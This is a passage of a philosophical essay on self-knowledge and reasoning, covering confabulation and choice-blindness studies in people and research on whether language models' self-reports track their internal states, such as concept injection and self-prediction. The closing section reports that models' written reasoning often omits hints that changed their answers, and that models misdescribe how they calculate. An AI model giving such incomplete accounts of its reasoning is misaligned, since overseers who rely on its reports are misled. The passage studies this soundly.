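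Some philosophers, including Burge, have denied that Peter's premises are about different singers. On one such view, he is thinking of Twin Pavarotti in both. His argument is then valid but his first premise is false, which is odd, since that premise expresses an accurate memory. Others accept that the premises are about different singers and say that Peter tacitly assumes they are the same man. He then makes the kind of factual mistake that any rational person might make. Burge also writes that a switched thinker is warranted in presuming that his concepts haven't changed, and that the resulting mistakes are more like "empirical errors" than unreasonable inferences.

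This last reply applies to cases that don't involve other planets. Suppose the traveller's brother once told her that Newport station has a left-luggage office, and the board now shows that the 9:20 goes to Newport. She concludes that she can leave her bag there when she arrives. But there are two Newports, and her brother meant the other one. She reasoned sensibly from what she knew. More careful introspection would not have revealed her mistake, but a map would have helped.

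Sorgiovanni argues that slow switching also affects what a person knows about his reasons. His example is Jack, who believes the ailment in his ankles is arthritis. Jack also knows arthritis is a disease of the joints and can't occur in the thigh, so he infers that the ailment in his ankles can't occur in the thigh. On Twin Earth, doctors use the word "arthritis" for a condition that can also occur in the thigh. Jack relies on medical experts for the word's meaning, so after a long stay there his beliefs are about that condition. His belief that he has it in his ankles now conflicts with his belief that the ailment in his ankles can't occur in the thigh. He thinks the two beliefs are consistent, and he has been neither careless nor irrational.

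On Burge's account, a person has a deductive reason to believe something only if he can infer it from warranted attitudes he already has. Jack's beliefs conflict, but he can't work that out from anything he believes, so he doesn't have an unrecognized reason to give one of them up. He is wrong about how the beliefs are logically related but right that he has no reason to change his mind.

Sorgiovanni then returns Jack, still unaware of the switches, to Earth. His beliefs about his ankles are consistent again, and he concludes correctly that he has no reason to think they can't all be true. But he reached this conclusion by judging that his beliefs are consistent, and he would have judged the same on Twin Earth, where they are inconsistent. Sorgiovanni compares him to a driver who happens to pick out a real barn in a district full of fakes. The driver's belief that he is looking at a barn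 is true and warranted, but it isn't knowledge. Sorgiovanni calls this "brute success", and thinks Jack's judgement about his own reasons is an example.

Jack's case doesn't refute the claim that judgements about one's reasons are immune to brute error, because his judgement is true on both planets. But it suggests that this immunity guarantees less than it seemed to, since Jack can be right about each of his thoughts, and about whether he has a reason to change his mind, while missing a contradiction between two of his beliefs. He also seems to reason critically as well as anyone else. If so, critical reasoning doesn't require a person to know his reasons on every occasion. Burge can accept this, since he says only that people must *normally* be able to know them.

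### A hundred beliefs

A toy calculation with invented figures shows how much a fallible review can achieve. Suppose the traveller has 100 beliefs about trains, and 30 rest on a source she has just learned is bad. She reviews all 100 and drops those she judges came from that source. A careful reviewer would drop 90% of the 30 and wrongly drop 10% of the other 70, while a guesser would drop half of each group.

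| | No review | Careful reviewer | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly supported beliefs dropped | 0 | 27 | 15 |
| Well-supported beliefs dropped | 0 | 7 | 35 |
| Badly supported beliefs kept | 30 | 3 | 15 |
| Well-supported beliefs kept | 70 | 63 | 35 |
| Badly supported share of the beliefs kept | 30% | about 5% | 30% |

The careful reviewer ends up with a much better set of beliefs, although she was wrong about where ten of her beliefs came from. The guesser ends up with half as many beliefs as before, and the same proportion of them are badly supported. If dropping a good belief is as harmful as keeping a bad one, she would have done better not to review her beliefs.

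The accuracy she needs also depends on her situation. If only 10 of the 100 beliefs rested on the bad source, the careful reviewer would drop nine of those and nine of the others, so on the same assumption her review would do as much harm as good. She could reduce the harm from false alarms by checking the beliefs she flagged instead of dropping them. Even a rather inaccurate review might then be worthwhile.

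These figures bear on Burge's claim that an unwarranted review can't add to the rationality of a person's reasoning. The guesser illustrates why a person's judgements about herself must be better than chance. But the careful reviewer gains a great deal from judgements that are only fairly reliable, and the figures are the same whether she got those judgements by inner observation, from her diary or in some way that only she could use. An argument from the usefulness of reflection therefore supports Burge's claim that such judgements must be reliable, but not his claim that they are immune to brute error.

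The table counts only results, so it doesn't show that Burge is wrong about normative directness. Suppose a railway clerk went through the traveller's diary and phone and judged where her beliefs came from, with the same rates of success and error as hers. If she dropped every belief he flagged, the figures would be the same. Burge would still say that the clerk's verdicts, unlike hers, are not in themselves reasons within her outlook, and that she must first have grounds for trusting him. As for the seven good beliefs that she drops after her own review, Burge could say that she was careless about them, that something in her had malfunctioned, or that her judgements about their sources were never authoritative self-knowledge. We can't tell from the error rates which of these explanations is true, or whether any of them is.

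## What studies of people show about self-knowledge and changes of mind

The error rates in the railway example were invented, but psychologists have tried to measure how often people are wrong about their own reasons. In many of these studies, researchers secretly influence what people choose or believe and then ask them for their reasons. Other studies ask whether people who can tell when they are likely to be wrong are also better at changing their minds.

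### Getting one's own reasons wrong

In the best-known study in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. They cited features such as the knit and the workmanship, according to the philosopher Pranav Ambardekar in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024). When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

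In another of the studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all of the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and were more likely to say, for example, that their mother used Tide.

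Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by asking what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. They supported this with a study in which participants judged a woman from a file about her and then estimated how various facts had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed what effect such facts would have. For judgements of her intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, such as how much they liked her, neither group's estimates were of any use. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that people show awareness of what influenced them only if they are more accurate than a suitably informed observer.

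These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected mistakes. The studies also don't show that people are wrong about what they believe or prefer. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do. A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers the right-hand pair may still know that she prefers it.

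She had no good reason to prefer it, since the stockings were identical. But people can also respond to a good reason and then misreport it. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when pressed. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had found to be no help, and all of them credited that instead. They had learned something true and useful from the swinging cord and acted on it. This fits Kornblith's view that a thinker can be sensitive to reasons without identifying them.

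Two papers argue that psychologists have drawn the wrong lesson from such studies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. Constantine Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, argues that people are often right about the considerations they acted on but don't know why those considerations struck them as reasons. On his view, the shopper may really have chosen the stockings for their knit, while their position explains why the knit seemed better. That may be so, but it would not help her much to review her choice, because she would examine the knit again and the stockings' position might mislead her again.

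A recent set of studies suggests that people report more accurately on their own choices when nothing is hidden from them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

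The participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, describing how they had made their choices more accurately than observers did. Each observer had seen all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy. This is good evidence that the participants knew something about their own choices that they hadn't worked out from the outside. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had told them in advance to notice how they were choosing, and the important features were in plain view. The studies also concerned preferences rather than beliefs, so they don't show that people know equally well what their beliefs are based on.

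### Defending a choice one did not make

In a choice blindness experiment, the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the first such study, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They pointed out the swap in only 13% of cases. In the rest, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

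That figure comes from Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, who suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They tested 64 people in two experiments on a computer, with eight swaps each. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the swaps, they identified 84% of them, including most of those they had not reported, and they rarely mistook a photograph they had chosen for a swapped one. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had still given reasons for choosing them.

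Participants' pupils also widened more after a swap, even when they didn't report it. This suggests that something about the picture surprised them, but they may not have consciously noticed the swap. The evidence for silent detection was also weaker in the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces and where 23 people reported 60% of the swaps at the time but later picked out only 29% of the ones they hadn't reported. So the 13% in the original study probably understates how many people noticed, though it is hard to say by how much.

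A participant who notices that her chosen photograph has been swapped, but defends the wrong one out of politeness, is not mistaken about her own mind. To show that false feedback about a choice changes what people think of themselves, researchers need to find effects that last after people have explained the choice.

### What people think afterwards

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran such an experiment during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then rated their agreement with 12 statements on issues that divided the two, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. He then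 asked them to explain some of the altered answers, added up the score with them, and asked again how they intended to vote. Another 47 people followed the same procedure with their real answers.

People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% corrected none. Their voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered score, compared with 1.7 millimetres towards the real score in the control group. The researchers reported that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About a third of participants moved between supporting a coalition and being undecided, or from one coalition to the other.

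The change may have been rational. If a voter learns that she agrees with the other coalition on most of the important issues, she has some reason to reconsider her vote. These voters had misleading evidence about their own opinions and reasoned from it fairly sensibly. Burge could say that a belief about one's own opinions taken from an altered form was never authoritative self-knowledge. But the experiment shows that people easily accept observational evidence about their own attitudes, which can lead them away from opinions they had good reasons to hold.

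In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to political questions in two experiments, the first with 140 participants. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. Both groups' attitudes were still shifted a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. Since the researchers controlled who gave arguments, this is evidence that arguing for an opinion can itself move people toward it, even if they never held it before.

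People may also lose track of what they used to think. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when participants later had to recall their original answers to a questionnaire, they gave a different answer for 70% of the statements on which they had accepted a false one, but for only 19% of the unaltered statements. Nisbett and Wilson report a similar finding by the psychologists Bem and McConnell, without any swapped answers. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing that they were free to refuse. Their opinions shifted without their realising it, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

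The effects on voting are less consistent. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a while. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration. Their original opinions seem to have still affected their confidence, even while they gave reasons for the opposite view.

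### Whether confabulation rules out privileged self-knowledge

In psychology, a confabulation is a sincere but invented explanation of one's own attitudes or behaviour. The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses such cases to argue that people know their own beliefs only by interpreting themselves, as they interpret others. He points out that people who confabulate feel as if they are introspecting. If people can't tell the two apart, he thinks, there is little reason to suppose that they have a special way of knowing their beliefs when they get them right.

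Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, reply that there usually is a difference, because people tend to be less confident when they confabulate. The Argentine result fits this, though it concerns confidence in an answer, not in an explanation. But Ambardekar, drawing on other studies, describes people who confabulate as typically very confident, so the reply works better for some cases than for others.

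*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* argues that people confabulate because they have a rational obligation to know the reasons for their attitudes and want to feel that they have met it. The paper takes this to support a distinctive kind of self-knowledge. One way to see the connection is that people expect the shopper to know why she prefers one pair of stockings, but nobody expects her to know how her eyes judge distance. The expectation would be odd if people could never meet it, but it would make just as much sense if they usually worked out their reasons by ordinary inference.

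Another defence is that privileged self-knowledge protects people from being persuaded that they believe something they don't. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* gives the example of Maya, who wants to convince Roman that climate change threatens civilisation. If Roman could know Maya's mind as well as she does, he might persuade her that she already agrees with him, and she would never argue about the climate. The paper allows that people sometimes fail to use this protection, and the Swedish voters who accepted the altered forms look like an example. But the voters had apparently good evidence that the answers were theirs, since they were on a form they had just filled in, whereas Maya would have only Roman's word.

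The paper also reports a more modest view from the philosopher John Greco, who thinks that knowledge of one's own mind can be as fallible as other knowledge and still be good enough for reasoning with others. The evidence on confabulation fits his view easily. That evidence is also compatible with people having privileged knowledge of what they believe, since most of the mistakes are about why they believe or prefer something, or what they thought earlier.

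### Confidence and changes of mind

A person can be good at judging whether she is right without knowing what her belief is based on. Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and they measure it by how well her confidence distinguishes her correct answers from her mistakes. Someone who is "fairly sure" of every answer has no metacognitive sensitivity, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong.

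Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, asked two samples of 381 and 417 people to make simple visual judgements about dots, a task unrelated to politics, and to rate their confidence. Those with more radical political attitudes were worse at telling when they had been right, and their confidence changed less when they saw further evidence after deciding. Differences in how well they judged the dots didn't explain these results.

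Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, with samples of 370 and 364 people. More dogmatic people were less likely to look for more information before settling on an answer, and their confidence had less influence on whether they looked. Their first answers were about as accurate as other people's, but their final answers were less accurate.

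Both studies are correlational. Poor self-monitoring might make people slow to revise their beliefs, but a general reluctance to reconsider could equally cause both problems. To test whether confidence itself matters, Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) varied it experimentally in *Subjective confidence predicts information seeking in decision making*. People judged two kinds of visual display equally accurately, but were less confident about one kind because its evidence was more mixed. They also asked for further information more often when they saw the mixed displays. The main experiment had only 20 participants, but a second with 50 gave the same result. These results show that accuracy alone can't explain when people look for more information, but they don't completely isolate confidence, because mixed evidence might itself make people want another look.

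In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), Rollwage and colleagues recorded brain activity while people saw new evidence after making a decision. When people were highly confident, their brains responded strongly to evidence that agreed with the decision and hardly at all to evidence against it. If so, a person with misplaced confidence not only sees no need to look for more evidence but also makes little use of it when it arrives.

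These experiments support the idea that a reliable signal about one's own thinking helps people revise their beliefs, which is the role Shea gives to the feeling of reliability. They give less support to Burge, because participants didn't have to identify their reasons. A more direct test would be to train some people to judge their own accuracy better, then check whether they revise their beliefs better than an untrained group.

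### Kornblith's criticism and reasoning with others

Kornblith uses the research on confabulation to argue that reflection is often unreliable. Ambardekar finds two arguments in his work. One is that reflecting on a belief improves it only if people can identify their reasons for holding it, which they often can't. The other is that people seldom change their minds for the better when they reflect. They remember evidence that supports their view and look harder for faults in evidence against it. They come away more confident but no more accurate, which Kornblith calls "self-congratulation".

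The Swedish research team's finding that people's views moved further after they argued for altered answers fits the second argument well. The studies of homes and films weaken the first, at least for choices whose important features are easy to see. Ambardekar accepts Kornblith's evidence for the sake of argument but denies that reflection always depends on knowing one's reasons. He imagines a detective who believes that the butler committed a murder but can't tell why he came to believe it. The detective goes through all the evidence again and realises that the businessman did it and framed the butler, so he corrects his belief without learning why he had held it.

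This is a good defence of reflection, but it makes self-knowledge less important, because the detective thinks only about the murder. He would need to know more about himself if he learned that a witness had lied but, like the traveller who had forgotten her source, couldn't remember which of his beliefs had come from that witness.

Ambardekar replies to the second argument that Kornblith considers only people who reflect alone. Other people are more likely than we are to disagree with our views, and better at finding faults in our arguments. Ambardekar cites a report on a three-question reasoning test in which 83% of people working alone got at least one question wrong, while nobody working in a group of three or more got any wrong. In similar experiments with a logic puzzle, at least one member of the group usually sees the answer and persuades the others.

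Puzzles like these have answers that people can recognise once someone explains them, but political arguments often don't. Ambardekar accepts that people sometimes become more entrenched when challenged on politics or religion. He claims only that Kornblith hasn't shown that reflection with others is unreliable. Even where such reflection works, it may not depend on self-knowledge. Someone who comes to understand the puzzle can drop her wrong answer because she sees why the right one is right, even if she never learns what misled her.

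Another experiment he cites, by Trouche and colleagues (2016), comes closer to Burge's concerns. The researchers showed participants their own arguments as if they were someone else's. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to do so if it was invalid. They judged their reasoning more accurately when they didn't know it was theirs, much like the traveller who takes her own questionnaire for a stranger's. But a participant would still have to learn that the argument was hers before she could apply that verdict to her belief as her own.

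## Whether language models' reports about themselves track their internal states

Researchers can record the numbers a language model computes as it works, change some of them, and compare what the model then writes about itself with what they changed. This is close to putting a particular thought into someone's head and asking whether she notices it. Psychologists can't do that with people, though they can secretly swap a photograph.

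### Where a model's statements about itself come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, which update each list using information from earlier tokens. The resulting numbers, called activations, are what researchers usually mean by the model's internal states. The model uses the activations at the last token to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training.

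Language models learn from text in which people often describe their own thoughts, and post-training can also teach a model what to say about itself. A model can therefore say something true about itself without drawing on the state that makes it true. A model that calls itself a language model may have learned to do so from text, much as a child learns from a book that her heart has four chambers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included plenty of negative feedback on such problems, another model trained on the same data could reach the same conclusion about it.

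Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to show introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. A model that claims to know something it doesn't know fails this test.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the description. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it isn't grounded if the model has merely learned to write it.
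- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through text that the model has already written. A model might work out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules by reading its own strange answers, but anyone else could do that too.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as a state of its own, and not just put it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", because the question invites that, and then write "love" because of the stimulation.

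Shoemaker's self-blind George learns what he believes by observing himself, which the internality condition excludes. Metacognitive representation is the closest of the four conditions to having a second-order belief and the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. None of the conditions requires Burge's special warrant or immunity to brute error, so a model could meet all four and still not meet his requirements for a critical reasoner.

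### Predicting their own answers

If a model has access to itself that other models lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than they can, even after they have been trained on examples of its behaviour. Binder and colleagues tested this by asking models about answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model for the second character of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

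The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same amount of data about the first. They then tested both on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, whereas GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, which a difference in general ability can't explain. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

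Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, yet the model's predictions of what it would do matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. That is some evidence of grounding, because its predictions changed along with its behaviour.

The models probably compute internally the answer they would give, then extract the property in question. This would explain why they failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Like the transparency method, this process can reveal an answer without revealing its basis.

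The models had no such advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time. Being swayed in this way is the behaviour in the study closest to revising a belief.

More recent models show some advantage in predicting themselves, even without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave a range of models tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own answer. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2 could also predict roughly how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, without writing out any reasoning when it made the prediction. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it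 gave when asked to choose immediately.

In these comparisons, a model might predict itself well because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and it would predict a near-copy well for the same reason. To address this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, included pairs of nearly identical models, such as two versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers from which training began.

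Song and colleagues studied 21 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which the model gave a higher probability. They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence. But the strength of a model's stated preferences correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25. After allowing for similarity between models, they found that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. They got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text.

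This is a more careful test of privileged access, but it covers a narrower ability. The questions were about English rather than what the model would write. A person can sincerely call "he don't know" ungrammatical and still say it every day. The models may have judged the sentences by what they had learned about grammar, without using the probabilities that govern their own writing. That counts against treating their grammar judgements as self-reports, but it doesn't show that they would fail Binder's test.

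### Inserting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment tests whether a model can detect a change made directly to its internal state. Lindsey first found the pattern of activations for a concept such as bread by recording the model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered.

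A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

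These successes are good evidence of accuracy, grounding and internality, at least for the bare report that a certain concept is present. Opus 4.1 often added details, for instance that an injected thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey could not check these details and suspects that some are invented.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. This report was grounded, since it depended on the model's earlier activations as well as on the text, but it was inaccurate because the researchers had put the word there.

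Other models often detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of usable trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, and suggest that the models really detect something odd but make up what it is.

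They also found that injections can make a model agree with strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a bias toward agreeing doesn't explain all its reports, but the bias does make the raw detection rates hard to take at face value.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a clearer exception in Gemma 3 27B, a model that processes both images and text. Gemma named 31.3% of injected concepts when asked about its thoughts, but only 3.3% when the researchers injected a concept without asking. Its correct answers therefore can't be due only to the injection making the word more likely. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, detected 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%, fewer than the 8.7% it mentioned when it wasn't asked about its thoughts.

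Detection rates may be low partly because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. When they removed from Gemma 3 27B the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its rate of false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. But post-training also seems to help models distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often in both. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, began to tell the two apart after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

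### Whether the reports register only that something is unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that two well-known kinds of experiment don't establish introspection in a strong sense. They hold that for a report to count as introspection in this sense, it must depend on more than the input, and the model must produce it by representing its own states.

In one kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a language model's activations. They show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. The sentences described actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. A model could often label these correctly by noticing which actions were morally wrong, without access to its activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on an arbitrary feature of the activations,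 the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models or better.

Concept injection avoids this objection because the text is the same whether or not a concept is injected. But in Lindsey's experiment, the model could answer correctly just by detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. These trials were unusual, but nobody had altered the activations directly.

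Like the Claude models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials. But they often reported injections on the "obsession" trials too. Even when the researchers let them choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test isn't enough to show introspection, but they don't conclude that the models lack it.

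They couldn't repeat the test on Claude, because outside researchers can't alter its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy out a sentence while also naming a concept injected into their activations as they processed it, so the models didn't simply mistake the concept for part of the text. But this doesn't show that Claude could distinguish an injection from a misleading prompt.

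A report that something is unusual could still be useful, as the traveller's feeling about her sum was. A model with such a signal would have something like the metacognition Shea describes, but it would not have the judgement about a particular belief or reason that Burge requires.

### Tracing the components behind a report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) examines how such reports come about. The researchers showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The visible text was the same either way, and the researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing.

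The models' results below are from tests that used the digits 0 to 9, in order, as labels. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Located an injected concept | Answered "none" when there was no injection | Located an injected random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 97% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 93% | 0% |

The results depended heavily on the labels. When the digits were in a random order, Llama answered "none" correctly only 13% of the time.

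Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced the answer. They copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, from one run into another. They found that 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% or 4% of the total, strongly affected whether the model reported an injection, and called these gate heads. One or two later heads, which they called router heads, influenced which position the model named.

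When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even when the router heads still carried information about the injection's position. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position 3% to 5% of the time.

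This is strong evidence that the reports are grounded and internal. Zou and colleagues think it also supports a functional kind of metacognition, since the model processes information about its state before it answers. But a fire alarm panel can have one part that registers smoke and another that shows which floor the smoke is on, and we wouldn't say the panel represents its own states as such. The study therefore doesn't settle whether these models meet Lindsey's fourth condition.

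The random patterns were as large as the injected concepts, so Zou and colleagues argue that the models weren't just detecting any large enough disturbance. Their argument is weaker than the table suggests, because they chose the concepts from those each model located best but didn't select the random patterns this way. The models may be sensitive to some kinds of disturbance and not others.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. Under the best conditions it was right 89.6% of the time, even though it had had no post-training. Half of the alterations were random patterns, so it must have located at least 79% of those. Unlike Zou's models, it had to name a position and couldn't answer "none", which may help explain the difference.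 When the researchers made the alteration at a later layer, its accuracy fell to 37.7%.

A simple classifier could also identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own reports were still no better than chance. The classifier beat chance even on an untrained network. An alteration evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model might learn to report which sentence was altered without having any broader ability to examine itself.

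Some models don't report alterations even though information about them is present in the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, altering several kinds of component while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their reports of whether anything had changed scored 0.5007. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes scored almost 1, so the test could have detected the ability in the others.

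One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence in that answer after an alteration, much like the people in the Argentine choice blindness study.

### Reports of reasons and methods

Detecting an injected concept is very different from knowing how one reached an answer. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate. In the best-known example, from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

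The school method is a good justification for the answer, but the model seems to have learned how people explain addition separately from how it adds. Its explanation is much like that of the traveller who cites the timetable when her belief really rests on last month's journey. If the total had been wrong, using the school method might have produced the right one, but it wouldn't have shown where the original calculation went wrong.

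Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is more than a report, because the text already written becomes input for what the model writes next, and later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the traveller adds up her journey time on paper, the written sum is part of how she gets her answer, and anyone can follow it. A trace that works this way can show how a model reached its answer without any introspection, since the information passes through the text.

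To test whether a reasoning trace leaves something out, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the trace, the trace has omitted something that affected the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

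The missing information may be present before the trace begins. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which classifiers predicted whether a model would use a hint, based on its activations before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers were as accurate as a second language model that read the whole trace.

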